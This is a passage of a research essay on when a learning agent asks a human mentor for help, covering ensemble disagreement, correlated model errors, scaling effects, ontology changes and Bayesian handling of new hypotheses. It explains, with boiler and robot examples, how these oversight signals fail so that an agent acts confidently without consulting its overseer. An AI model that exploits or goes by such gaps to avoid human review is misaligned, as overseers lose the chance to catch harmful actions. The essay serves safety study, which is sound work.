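The p in the bound is the probability the models give the event, which may be very different from how often the event happens. If both models put the failure of a gauge at one in a billion and gauges fail every year, the bound allows them to disagree completely each time a gauge fails. This mismatch can't last long if one of the models is true. But if none of the models in the class is true, the agent may meet events every week to which its models give almost no probability.

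Disagreement may not return in that case either, because two false models can make the same wrong prediction after a shift as easily as before it. When they do, the agent doesn't ask.

The bound also depends on how the agent behaves. The models come to agree about the consequences of the agent's actual policy, so an action that the policy never takes has p equal to zero. If the operators give the agent a new task and it acts differently, its models may disagree about the consequences even though nothing in the boiler room has changed.

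Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's models also come to agree about another policy if the agent keeps taking that policy's actions with at least some fixed fraction of the probability the policy gives them. The agreement holds for any fixed number of steps ahead. The mentor's policy meets the condition only while the agent keeps asking the mentor with some minimum probability.

The 2d/p bound weakens as queries become rare. If the agent queries the mentor with a probability of 1 percent at each step, the chance that the mentor makes the next three choices is one in a million. Until d falls below half a millionth, the bound doesn't restrict how much the models disagree about where those choices would lead. An agent that seldom defers can thus have models that agree closely about its own future but disagree widely about what would happen if the mentor took over.

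### Ensembles in place of a plausible set

Neural networks usually learn in one phase and act in another. Cohen and colleagues point out that this separation assumes away a serious problem. When a learner's actions affect what it sees next, the situations it meets after training may look nothing like the ones it trained on. Their imitator avoids this problem by always keeping the option to ask for help.

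A designer who trains networks once and then deploys them needs some other sign that the situation has changed. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is a natural candidate. The members usually share the same architecture and training data, but they start from different random weights and see the data in different orders.

The hope rests on Quint's (2026) observation in *Perturb and Correct* that models that are nearly indistinguishable on familiar data can behave very differently after a shift. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, a problem that Alexander D'Amour and co-authors made widely known. The training data don't determine what a network does elsewhere, so several networks might behave differently there, which would reveal that the data had left the matter open.

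Menda and co-workers built their 2019 learner, EnsembleDAgger, on this idea. It extends DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the states the learner reaches and the learner retrains on those labels. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the rule, the expert and each policy in the ensemble propose an action at every step. The learner's average action counts as safe only if it is close enough to the expert's and the standard deviation of the policies' proposals is below a threshold.

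Suppose five networks propose opening a valve to 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42 of its range. The spread is about 0.014, below a threshold of 0.05, so the disagreement test lets the learner act. If the proposals were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the spread would be 0.14 and the expert would act instead. If all five networks proposed 0.9 when the right answer was 0.4, the spread would be zero and the test would still let the learner act. EnsembleDAgger would catch that mistake in training because the expert proposes an action at every step, but a deployed agent that consults the expert only when the spread is high would miss it.

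### Unfamiliar text

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) report that language models disagree more on unfamiliar text. They measured how much better an ensemble's pooled prediction of the next piece of text is than the average member's. They call this difference spread, and it is zero when all the members agree. Spread was higher on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times higher.

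But larger models disagree less. Across 72 comparisons of public models and a family of small models trained for the study, spread fell roughly in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where N is the number of parameters and γ lies between about 0.08 and 0.20. Models ten times larger therefore have about 17 to 37 percent less spread. Spread on the specialised texts followed the same kind of law but started higher.

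Less disagreement would be harmless if it only meant that the models had less left to disagree about. To check this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split a model's avoidable error into two parts. Pooling the members' predictions removes the first part, which equals the spread. The second part remains because the members share it, so comparing them can't reveal it. The shared part fell faster with size than the spread did, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33. Disagreement therefore seems to account for a larger share of the avoidable error in larger models.

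This is moderately good news for designers who want an agent to ask when its networks disagree. The result depends on an estimate of how much error is unavoidable, though. Nobody knows the exact amount, and under some estimates the share grows only slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that in larger public models, spread was better than a single model's uncertainty at picking out the passages with the most avoidable error. They estimated that error by comparison with a larger reference model, so the test would miss any mistake the reference model also makes.

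A designer could still go wrong by keeping an old threshold. The same law predicts that replacing the members with models a hundred times larger lowers the spread by 31 to 60 percent. An agent that asks whenever the spread passes a fixed level would then ask less often, including about passages that the larger models still get wrong together.

### Robots that meet a moved bowl

Robots give a more direct test, because a researcher can see whether the robot fails. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They made four copies of it and added small random changes to each copy's weights, instead of training several networks. They then measured how much the planned movements differed among the copies and the original.

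One study ran 6,000 simulated attempts at household tasks under 12 kinds of shift, in which objects had moved, the surroundings had changed, or objects had a new colour, texture or size. Its main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen failure shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen success, where guessing would score 0.5. This averaged 0.866 and was highest, at 0.961, when the layout of the objects had changed. In one of those runs, the robot put a bowl where the plate used to be, and the disagreement passed the alarm level before the failure.

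The worst result was 0.640, in another set of tests with moved objects. The robot succeeded in only 21 percent of those attempts, so the signal was weakest in a case where it badly needed help.

Lee and Har turned disagreement into an alarm by setting a threshold that at most 5 percent of successful runs in familiar conditions should exceed. Under the shifts, the alarm would have classified about 76 percent of runs correctly if half had been failures. It also came late, on average 56 percent of the way through the failed runs it caught. A robot that asked for help at that point would often have already dropped or misplaced something.

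Lee and Har also tried an alarm that responds to unfamiliar inputs without comparing policies. In simulation it did worse than disagreement, averaging 0.736. But it did better on a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and then had to pick up a black one, scoring 0.948 against 0.862 for disagreement. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs and failures are more likely to coincide in such a simple setting.

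A robot can succeed in a situation it has never seen, so recognising unfamiliar inputs is generally different from predicting failure. The system in *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) recognised unfamiliar inputs with a score of 0.945 on the same scale, but predicting failure among those inputs was harder. Its failure predictor scored 0.850 after the robot had made 60 movements, and only 0.791 without information about how the task was progressing. Other designs, such as the one in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), also raise an alarm when an input lies far from the training data.

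### Learners that ask when their networks disagree

These experiments only observed the robots, whereas ThriftyDAgger (2021) acts on disagreement during training. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the robot requests help either when an ensemble of policies disagrees, which it treats as a sign that the state is new, or when its estimated chance of completing the task is low.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compares both DAgger variants with its own method, AIM. AIM trains a separate network to predict whether the expert would want to step in, rather than comparing policies. The network learns from examples where the learner's action differed from the expert's. Each learner could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time, and then acted alone in two simulated tasks, driving and moving through a maze of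 rooms.

| Method | Expert's share of training steps, driving | Success alone, driving | Expert's share of training steps, maze | Success alone, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 55% | 60% | 36% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 21% | 58% | 27% | 42% |
| AIM | 24% | 82% | 9% | 63% |
| The expert itself | – | 84% | – | 78% |

In one driving run, the car in front suddenly turned right and the learner needed help, but the ensemble's spread stayed below the threshold for requesting it. Later, the spread exceeded the threshold on a bend the learner could handle by itself. On a straight test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM triggered requests only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger triggered them along the whole stretch.

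Cai and colleagues attribute the missed requests to training, which makes the networks agree on states that appear often in training, even if the action they agree on differs from the expert's. This is a different problem from an unfamiliar input, and the Bayesian imitator wouldn't have it, because repeated evidence about the expert's choices would eliminate models that get those choices wrong.

The comparison has limits. The experts were trained networks that behaved consistently, and a tired person might not. Cai and colleagues invented AIM, and they report the best version of each learner from every training run. AIM also needs the expert to watch its first two runs. Its predictor learns from states where the expert has acted, so in a truly new state its output is a single network's guess. The results show that ensemble spread can be a poor guide to when help is needed, but they don't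 show that AIM would do better after a large shift.

### Why networks are wrong together

Disagreement can reveal a mistake only if at least one member doesn't make it. Suppose each of five networks is wrong about 20 percent of unfamiliar inputs. If their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong on only 0.03 percent of inputs. If instead half of each network's mistakes come from something that misleads all five in the same way, the networks agree on a wrong answer for at least 10 percent of unfamiliar inputs, and the agent asks no question. Adding a hundred networks of the same kind doesn't lower that figure.

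Shared data can mislead every member of an ensemble. If a warning lamp was lit in all the training examples with high pressure, a network can predict the pressure from the lamp and ignore the gauge. If the lamp is easier to learn from, every network may learn to use it, because an ensemble contains only the solutions that training tends to find. If the bulb then fails while the pressure is high, they all predict normal pressure. An ideal Bayesian agent would also have models that use the gauge, and the data wouldn't change the odds between the two kinds of model because both fit it equally well.

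A shared architecture can have the same effect. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of networks that process data arranged as connected points. The networks were trained independently but converged to very similar predictions. Even when a shift in the data increased their errors, combining their predictions improved the prediction score by less than 3 percent.

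*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a useful measure called average wrong agreement, which is how often two ensemble members give the same wrong answer, averaged over all pairs and test inputs. In its worked example, five models classify three inputs, which makes 30 pairwise comparisons. Both models give the same wrong answer in 12 of these, so the measure is 0.4. In another 7, both are wrong but disagree. An agent that compared two of these models at random and asked only when they disagreed would act on a wrong answer in 40 percent of cases. Average accuracy and average disagreement alone aren't enough to calculate this rate.

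Shared pretraining matters most for current systems, since developers usually build on one large pretrained model. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to settle on closely related solutions, which leaves too little diversity for an ensemble to be much use. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss for small language models. They trained one model for a while, then continued the training several times with the remaining data in different orders. If the shared part is a fraction s of the whole training run, the share of the spread that disappears, compared with fully independent models, is about

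$$0.857\, s^{0.445}.$$

Sharing the first 1 percent of training removes about 11 percent of the spread. Sharing half removes 63 percent, and by extrapolation, sharing 90 percent would remove 82 percent. LoRA, which takes less compute, freezes the shared model and trains a small set of additional weights for each member. When members split off after 62.5 percent of training, LoRA cut the remaining spread by a further factor of two to four. By the formula, such an ensemble keeps about 8 to 15 percent of the disagreement that independent training would have produced.

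Agreement between models still carries some information after a shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests ways to predict how well image classifiers will perform on shifted data without the right answers. Estimates based on how often models agree had a rank correlation of 0.979 with actual performance on one shifted data set and 0.926 on another, although the models' stated confidence was badly off on both. An overseer could use such estimates to notice that an agent is doing worse than usual across a thousand inputs. They would be much less useful for identifying which of those inputs the agent should have asked about.

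### Do large networks stop disagreeing?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reported that disagreement can collapse as models grow, and proposed averaging as the reason. Suppose several ensembles each average the predictions of many networks. If the networks' probabilities for an answer have a standard deviation of 0.2, averages over 12 independent networks have a standard deviation of only about 0.06. As the ensembles grow, their averages approach the same number, so there is almost no disagreement between them, even if the individual networks differ widely.

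Kirsch took 24 classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data. He measured disagreement between single classifiers, then between the averaged predictions of pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about the house numbers, and disagreement gradually became a worse way to distinguish house numbers from the kinds of photographs used in training.

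He also hypothesizes that one large network may work like such a group, because its layers average over many internal components. Similarly, in theory, infinitely wide networks learn the same function from any random start under suitable conditions, so an ensemble of them would never disagree.

His results for real networks are more mixed. He trained ensembles of ten simple networks, at several widths, on handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less about digits and about pictures of clothing, which were new to them. Yet their disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better than that of narrower networks. Fellaji and Pennerath had found that this separation clearly worsened in similar networks trained on photographs.

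A fall in disagreement doesn't necessarily mean a loss of information, which fits what Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found in language models. An agent that asks only when disagreement passes a fixed threshold would ask less as disagreement fell. If unfamiliar inputs still produce more disagreement than familiar ones, a designer can lower the threshold, but someone has to notice that it needs lowering, and testing it requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs.

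### Keeping the members different

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried the simple remedy of rewarding members for disagreeing during training. Disagreement increased at every model size, but each member also became worse at predicting text, which largely cancelled the benefit of pooling them. The team concluded that the extra disagreement came mainly from the members' worse performance and that the reward was pointless.

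A more selective method, D-BAT, rewards members for agreeing on the training data and disagreeing on other data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) reports that in experiments this can help against shortcuts such as reading the lamp instead of the gauge. D-BAT needs examples of the other data, so the designers have to anticipate roughly what kind of shift is coming. The paper also shows that some formulas used to train networks to disagree are flawed, because a network can get the best possible score without disagreeing as much as it could.

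Other methods try to get several ensemble members from a single trained network. Quint's method adds random changes to one layer, then adjusts the next layer to cancel their effect on a set of familiar inputs. These networks agree on those inputs but can disagree elsewhere. Quint reports a good balance between accuracy on familiar inputs and detection of unfamiliar ones, with much less computation than training an ensemble.

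Kirsch instead looked for smaller networks inside a large one. He selected ten overlapping subsets of the weights in a single wide digit classifier, choosing them to be as different as possible while each still classified digits well. These subsets disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks. On large image classifiers, a simpler version helped to identify images that the classifier was likely to get wrong, but made the stated probabilities less accurate.

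The most direct remedy is to train every member separately from the beginning, which costs several times as much. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses an ensemble of complete robot policies that turn random noise into a movement step by step. It compares the directions in which different members would change the same half-formed movement. Few developers could afford this for the largest models, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists as an open question whether anything cheaper can counteract the collapse. Separate training also doesn't remove mistakes that come from shared data.

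Too much disagreement can also do harm. When Lee and Har tuned their method on the real robot, tripling the random changes from their best setting lowered its score from 0.75 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. In the Bayesian designs, a model stays in the plausible set only if it predicts well, so its disagreement is a reason to doubt the others. Disagreement from a network whose weights were altered at random is a much weaker reason. If its designers make it disagree about everything outside the training data, its disagreement shows only that an input is new, and the agent will ask the mentor about many situations it could have handled.

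## Does a change of ontology bring the disagreement back?

A frost or a moved bowl changes only the agent's situation, but its models can also change while the situation stays the same. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and states that a model uses to describe a world, and an ontological change enlarges or replaces that set. Suppose the boiler agent's models include pressure, heat and whether the seam is cracked. If the agent then learns about metal fatigue, damage that builds up each time the pressure rises and falls, it gains a property that none of its models contained.

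A change of ontology can bring the disagreement back by adding a model whose predictions differ from the others, and the agent may then start asking for guidance again. If the change only redescribes predictions the agent already made, the disagreement does not return. A change can also leave the predictions alone but make it unclear what the agent's goal refers to. The agent can then be unsure what to do even though it is sure what will happen, and whether it asks depends on how its designers defined the goal.

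### A model nobody had thought of

Ordinary Bayesian updating can't add the fatigue model. A model outside the class has a weight of zero, and evidence can't raise it. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. A common remedy, which Abner Shimony suggested in 1970, is to include a catch-all hypothesis that means "none of the above". When somebody formulates a new model, the agent moves some of the catch-all's weight to it.

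Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed axioms for how beliefs should change as awareness grows. The central idea is that the odds between old possibilities stay fixed. If $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before the discovery and $\pi_1$ those after it, then for any two old events E and F

$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)}=\frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)} .$$

Suppose the evidence has left two world models, with weights of about 0.63 and 0.37. Under both, raising the pressure is worth 0.9 and holding it is worth 0.5, and the agent has learned that the engineer raises it on days like this, so it raises the pressure without asking. Now somebody adds a fatigue model, in which the seam has held so far but will burst the next time the pressure goes up. If the fatigue model gets a weight of 0.05, the old weights shrink proportionally, to 0.60 and 0.35.

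With β at 0.90, the two old models fill the plausible set, so the agent ignores the new one and raises the pressure. With β at 0.99, the new model enters the set, the worst-case value of raising the pressure falls to 0, and the agent itself would choose to hold. It still draws one of the old models with probability 0.95, and under either of them the engineer's way is worth 0.4 more than the agent's cautious plan. With the same random noise as in the first boiler example, the probability that the agent asks therefore rises from 0 to 19 percent.

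The imitator can react more strongly. Suppose its two old models of the engineer, with the same weights, give probability 1 to her raising the pressure, and a new model gives probability 1 to her holding it. With α at 0.01, all three models are plausible and the lowest probability they give each action is 0, so the imitator asks every time. With α at 0.1, the new model is excluded and the imitator never asks.

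In both designs, deference returned without any new observation. It may not last long, because the new model loses nearly all its weight if the engineer raises the pressure and the seam holds.

### Should the old odds stay fixed?

Suppose the pipes are knocking and the agent has two models. In the first, with weight 0.8, a sticking valve causes the noise. In the second, with weight 0.2, the valve works and the noise is a fluke. Then the engineer mentions that trapped air also makes pipes knock. The agent adds a third model, in which the valve works and trapped air causes the noise, and gives it weight 0.5, which leaves the old models with 0.4 and 0.1. The odds between the old models are still 4 to 1. But the odds that the valve is sticking have gone from 4 to 1 in favour to 3 to 2 against, because the valve also works in the new model.

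It matters whether the rule applies to complete models or to statements such as "the valve works". In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples Anna Mahtani published in 2021 by separating two stages. The agent first revises the set of possibilities it is aware of, then extends its probabilities to the new set.

*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) asks whether the Bayesian practice of leaving unaffected beliefs unchanged extends to cases where an agent becomes aware of new possibilities. In a summary of the joint work, Stefánsson says that keeping the old odds is not generally appropriate and that the arguments for it are not compelling, but that a more restricted principle is right. The knocking-pipes example suggests why a restriction is needed, since the new explanation bears on one old statement more than on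 the other.

Other accounts loosen the rule. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) lets the relative likelihood of old possibilities change. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old possibilities. Schipper (2025) shows in a preliminary note that someone with a tiny doubt about their prior may switch to another prior when they become aware of something new, and so appear to break the rule.

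The dispute is less serious for a deferring agent than it looks, because the plausible set depends on the weights of complete models. Keeping the odds between the old models fixed seems reasonable unless the discovery also gives a reason to doubt one of them. The weight given to the new model matters more, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine it.

### How much weight should a newcomer get?

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1 percent of its dishes and a careless one 20 percent. All five tests come back positive, which favours a careless kitchen over a careful one by 3.2 million to 1. But even a careless kitchen had only a 0.032 percent chance of producing that result, so she considers a new hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always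 give a positive result. Under this hypothesis the five results have a probability of 1, which is 3,125 times their probability under a careless kitchen. If all three hypotheses start with equal weight, the new one ends with a probability of 99.97 percent.

An agent in her position would not ask anyone. Even with β at 0.99, the new hypothesis fills the plausible set by itself, so the agent goes from being nearly sure of one explanation to nearly sure of another. If a new hypothesis contradicts two old models like those of the boiler, the set contains a disagreement only when the new hypothesis has a weight between 1 − β and β, or between 0.1 and 0.9 for β = 0.9. The agent ignores the new hypothesis if its weight is below this range and drops the old models if it is above.

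Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two ways to set the weight of a new hypothesis. The agent can choose the present weight directly, or it can choose a prior weight, as if the hypothesis had been there from the start, and update it on the old evidence. They favour the second whenever a new hypothesis comes in, because the old evidence might have no influence on a direct choice. Neither method determines which number the agent should choose.

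They also decline to give the catch-all a definite weight, since it makes no predictions. The agent therefore knows the odds between its listed hypotheses but not the chance that the truth is among them. The pessimistic agent can't add the catch-all to its plausible set, because no plan would then have a worst case above 0. The agent would defer at every step, and no observation could count against the catch-all. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who assign a probability and a utility to discoveries they expect but can't yet describe. Designers could supply such numbers for an agent, but then the numbers would determine how often it asked, whatever it had observed.

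### An endless supply of new models

Adding a new model is risky because whoever invents it can look at the evidence first. After 100 flips of a fair coin, anyone can write down a model that assigns that exact sequence a probability of 1. The fair-coin model assigns it about $10^{-30}$, so the new model ends up with almost all the posterior weight even if its prior weight is only $10^{-20}$.

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines whether an agent that adds new models over time still converges on the truth. The agent does if it adds only finitely many, and its predictions then merge strongly with the truth, over the whole infinite future. If it keeps adding models forever, it can fail to converge, even if it had the true model from the start.

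In the counterexample, the coin is fair and the agent already has the fair model. The agent reserves some prior weight for new models and gives each newcomer half of what remains in the reserve. Every newcomer fits all past flips perfectly and is wrong about the next one. Suppose the reserve starts at half the total weight and the tenth newcomer gives heads a probability of 0.9. This newcomer gets only 1/2048 of the prior weight. But if more than 12 flips have passed since the ninth arrived, it gets more than two thirds of the posterior, because every other model has lost half its likelihood on nearly every flip. The agent's probability of heads is then at least 0.6. Later newcomers have the same effect if the gaps between them grow by one flip each time.

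An agent with β = 0.95 might have both the fair model and the newcomer in its plausible set and ask again, or it might have only the newcomer and not ask. Its forecasts keep going wrong in both cases.

Sterkenburg and de Heide fix this by treating each new model as if it had predicted the old evidence exactly as well as the agent did, so it starts with only the share of prior weight it receives. The tenth new model would then start with about 0.05 percent. They prove that, once somebody has formulated the true model, the agent's forecasts for the next step converge on the truth with probability 1, whichever models are added later.

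They leave longer forecasts as an open question, which matters for Cohen and Hutter's agent because it plans many steps ahead. The theorem also concerns the agent's average forecast, so it doesn't show that individual models in a plausible set come to agree, or that deference fades, when new models keep arriving.

The rule can delay a justified warning. Suppose the food inspector gives a prior of 1 percent to the new hypothesis that the test strips are contaminated, and nearly all the rest to the careless kitchen. If the five past results count as evidence, the new hypothesis jumps to 97 percent. Under the forward-looking rule it stays at 1 percent, and three more positive tests raise it to 56 percent. In the boiler example, counting past readings wouldn't help the fatigue model, because the old models predict the same readings. Whether the agent heeds a warning based on the fatigue model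 depends almost entirely on the prior weight somebody chose for it.

Neither Sterkenburg and de Heide nor Wenmackers and Romeijn address when an agent should look for new models. Poor predictions are an obvious trigger, and they worked for the inspector. But they wouldn't prompt a search for metal fatigue, because the old models predict everything correctly until the seam bursts.

### The same predictions in new words

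Now suppose the agent replaces a description in terms of pressure and temperature with one in terms of moving molecules. Every sequence of observations and rewards keeps the probability it had, after every history and action. Deference can't return, for the following reasons:

1. The likelihood ratios are the same, so the evidence gives each model the same weight as before.
2. The plausible set therefore has the same members.
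3. Each policy has the same value in each model, because that value depends only on the probabilities of future rewards.
4. The deferral rule compares these values, so the query probability doesn't change.

The imitator's case is even simpler because its rule uses only the models' weights and the probabilities they assign to the demonstrator's actions. The total variation distance between a model and its redescription is 0.

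This holds only if each model keeps its weight when the ontology changes. If designers instead recompute the prior from description lengths in the new language, it could change a great deal. For example, a model with a weight of 1 in 10,000 would rise to about 9 percent if its description became 10 bits shorter and the others kept their lengths.

Splitting a model can also change the result. Suppose a dissenting model of the engineer has a weight of 0.06 and α is 0.05, so the imitator includes it. If the new language has two descriptions of that model, each with half the weight, the first has a weight of 0.03 but needs 0.0485 to be included. The imitator drops both, although the disagreement is as large as before. If designers can recognise models with identical predictions, they can avoid this by combining them before applying the cut-off.

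### When the goal loses its referent

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning, even if the new model predicts better. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

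He proposes a way to translate the goal. Both models have a finite number of hidden states, and they share the same actions and sensor readings. A map φ sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a second map goes back. The maps should pass two tests:

- Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back. This should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction.
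- Translated states should produce the same sensor readings as the originals.

The method measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that φ maps it to.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it stands in a corridor with four cells. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs of a simple search, φ matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It mapped the new middle cell to each of the two old middle cells with probability about one half. The agent's goal therefore becomes standing at the new right end, as one would expect.

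The same map translates other goals less well. If the original goal had been the second cell from the left, the map would make the new second cell worth 1 and the middle cell worth about 0.5. The middle cell gets this value because no single old cell corresponds to it, not because the agent is uncertain about its own position.

Stuart Armstrong, the first author of the paper on riggable learning, uses the term "model splintering" for cases where concepts that worked in one model stop working in another. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" name the same place in the four-cell corridor but different places in the five-cell corridor.

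According to *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021), two models have a common underlying model if a relation between their possible worlds preserves probabilities. The corridor models fail this condition if each gives all its cells equal probability, because the old left end then has a probability of 1/4, while the new left end, its only counterpart, has 1/5.

### Can models agree on every observation and disagree about what to do?

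If the goal refers to reward that the agent observes, two models that give the same probabilities to every observation and reward after every action must give every policy the same value. (Agreement about the agent's usual actions isn't enough, as the cracked-seam model showed.) De Blanc points out that AIXI avoids ontological crises because its goal is defined by its percepts, which don't change. He finds this unsatisfying because the designers care about what happens in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for it.

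If the goal refers to states of the world, the models can disagree. Suppose an agent can predict the result of every action in the five-cell corridor but gives equal weight to the two readings of its goal. The fifth cell is best under one reading and the fourth under the other. If the agent must pick one cell and stay there, each choice has a worst case of 0. An agent that included both readings in its plausible set and kept the zero condition would ask its mentor. An agent that compared only predictions would find no disagreement and would go to whichever cell happened to rank higher under its translation.

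A change of ontology can also make a mentor's advice ambiguous. Suppose the engineer once told the agent to keep the strain on the seam below a limit. A more detailed model distinguishes the weld from the metal beside it, which the heat of welding has weakened. If only the metal beside the weld is over the limit, the agent can't tell from the instruction whether it may raise the pressure. More gauge readings won't help, because they would be the same under either meaning of "the seam".

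This seems a good reason to ask the engineer, since she may know what she meant or can decide now. But she has to understand the question, and de Blanc notes that programmers may not understand an ontology their agent has learned from experience. His maps show how translation could change the question's meaning. If the agent describes the new middle cell in the old four-cell terms and translates the description back, it has only a 28 percent chance of getting the middle cell and a 72 percent chance of getting one of its neighbours. The agent would do better to teach the mentor the new distinction than to translate its question into her old terms.

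The argument that an agent should defer when its goal becomes ambiguous is plausible, but no theorem or experiment supports it. The theorems about the pessimistic agent and the imitator don't cover goals that refer to hidden states. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large ontologies, and his test included neither a mentor nor a choice about when to ask one.

### Can an agent that considers every model meet a new one?

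One might reply that a good enough agent never meets a new hypothesis. If its hypothesis class contains every computer program that outputs probabilities, one of those programs already describes metal fatigue, and "discovering" fatigue only means that the agent now gives that program more weight. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes a similar way to represent discovery, in which the agent starts with an event that contains whatever it doesn't yet understand and divides that event further with each discovery.

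For an ideal agent, the reply mostly succeeds. The models' weights change only with the evidence, and the earlier limits on returning disagreement apply. The reply also gives every new model a prior weight, which reverse Bayesianism could not do. The $2^{-n}$ weighting also guards against models invented after the fact. A program that lists the results of 100 fair coin flips needs about 100 bits, so it starts with about $2^{-100}$ of the weight. This cancels its $2^{100}$ advantage over a fair-coin model in fitting those results.

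However, Sterkenburg and de Heide write that no Bayesian agent can include every possible truth in its prior, even in theory. They cite a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam. For any agent whose forecasts a computer can calculate, a program can run the agent and generate a sequence in which each outcome is the one of two that the agent considers less likely. The agent gives each outcome in this sequence a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first n outcomes together a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. If its prior had given the true program a weight of one in 1,000, this probability could never fall below one in 1,000, but it does after ten steps. The same argument rules out every other positive weight, so the prior must give the true program no weight at all.

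Putnam's argument shows that every computable agent leaves out some computable truth. An agent that weighed every program would escape this argument only because no computer can calculate its forecasts. But the argument doesn't show that the omitted truth matters to the agent's task. Putnam's sequence is built by calculating the agent's forecasts and doing the opposite. A boiler doesn't do this, so the sequence may never arise in a boiler's behavior.

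The time it takes to search the class is a more ordinary limit. There are about $10^{12}$ programs of 40 bits, and an agent that examined a million per second would get through them in 13 days. Searching the 60-bit programs at the same rate would take about 36,000 years. In practice, a program the agent hasn't reached yet is a new hypothesis, even if the agent's prior formally gives it weight.

Finding the true model late can remove the agent's chance to defer. Suppose the true model takes 50 bits and puts the chance of heads at 0.5, while a false model at 0.6 starts with nearly all the weight. For an ideal agent, the true model would catch up after about 1,700 flips. Around that point, with β at 0.95, both models would be in the agent's plausible set for about 290 flips on average, and it could ask throughout. An agent with limited computation might reach the true model only after 5,000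 flips. By then the evidence outweighs the model's low prior so heavily that it immediately becomes the only plausible model, and the agent switches forecasts without its plausible models ever disagreeing.

Designers could have the agent ask whenever a newly found model changes its plans, instead of only when the plausible set contains two models. No theorem or experiment supports this suggestion. Sterkenburg and de Heide's positive results don't cover a search that never ends and gives each new model full credit for how well it fits past data.

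## Can a wrong model agree with the truth until the agent has almost stopped asking?

Disagreement can return late even if nobody adds a model. A wrong model that was in the class from the start can make the same predictions as the true one for thousands of steps and then diverge. As with the twin models for untried actions, the odds between the two stay the same until their predictions differ, so earlier learning cannot rule out the wrong one. The agent's behavior at that point depends on how it combines its models and whether it still considers the true one plausible.

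### One late departure, three agents

Suppose an agent is learning to act as the boiler's engineer would. The true model of the engineer predicts that she will hold the pressure steady at step 10,000. A late-departing model gives the same probabilities as the true one until then, but predicts that she will raise the pressure at step 10,000. The true model starts with a weight of 0.1 and the late-departing one with 0.2. Early evidence eliminates all the other models, leaving the true model with one third of the weight and the late-departing one with two thirds. The odds favour the wrong model by 2 to 1 from the first step through step 9,999.

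An agent that acts on its single most probable model raises the pressure at step 10,000. If the engineer then shows it what she would have done, the wrong model loses all its weight, so the agent follows that model only once, though that may be enough to burst the boiler. An agent that draws its action from the average of its models raises the pressure with probability 2/3.

With α at 0.001, both models are in the imitator's plausible set. The true model rules out raising and the wrong one rules out holding, so the imitator is certain to ask. The engineer holds, which eliminates the wrong model.

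The result also depends on the weight of the late-departing model:

| How the agent chooses | Late-departing model weighs 2/3 | Late-departing model weighs 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on its most probable model | Raises | Holds |
| Draws from the average of its models | Raises with probability 0.67 | Raises with probability 0.0001 |
| Takes the minimum over its plausible set | Asks | Holds |

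In the last column, the late-departing model is too light for the plausible set, so it has no effect on the imitator.

A departure can also be gradual. Suppose that from step 10,000 the wrong model gives raising a probability of 0.1 at every step, while the engineer always holds. The imitator then asks one time in ten, and each answer lowers the odds on the wrong model by a tenth. If that model starts with two thirds of the weight, it leaves the set after about 70 questions, over some 700 steps. The imitator never raises the pressure on its own in that time, because the true model still gives raising a probability of 0.

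### Does the true model stay in the set?

While the true model is in the plausible set, the imitator can't take any action by itself with a higher probability than the engineer would, whatever the other models predict. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model probably never leaves. If w is its prior weight, then

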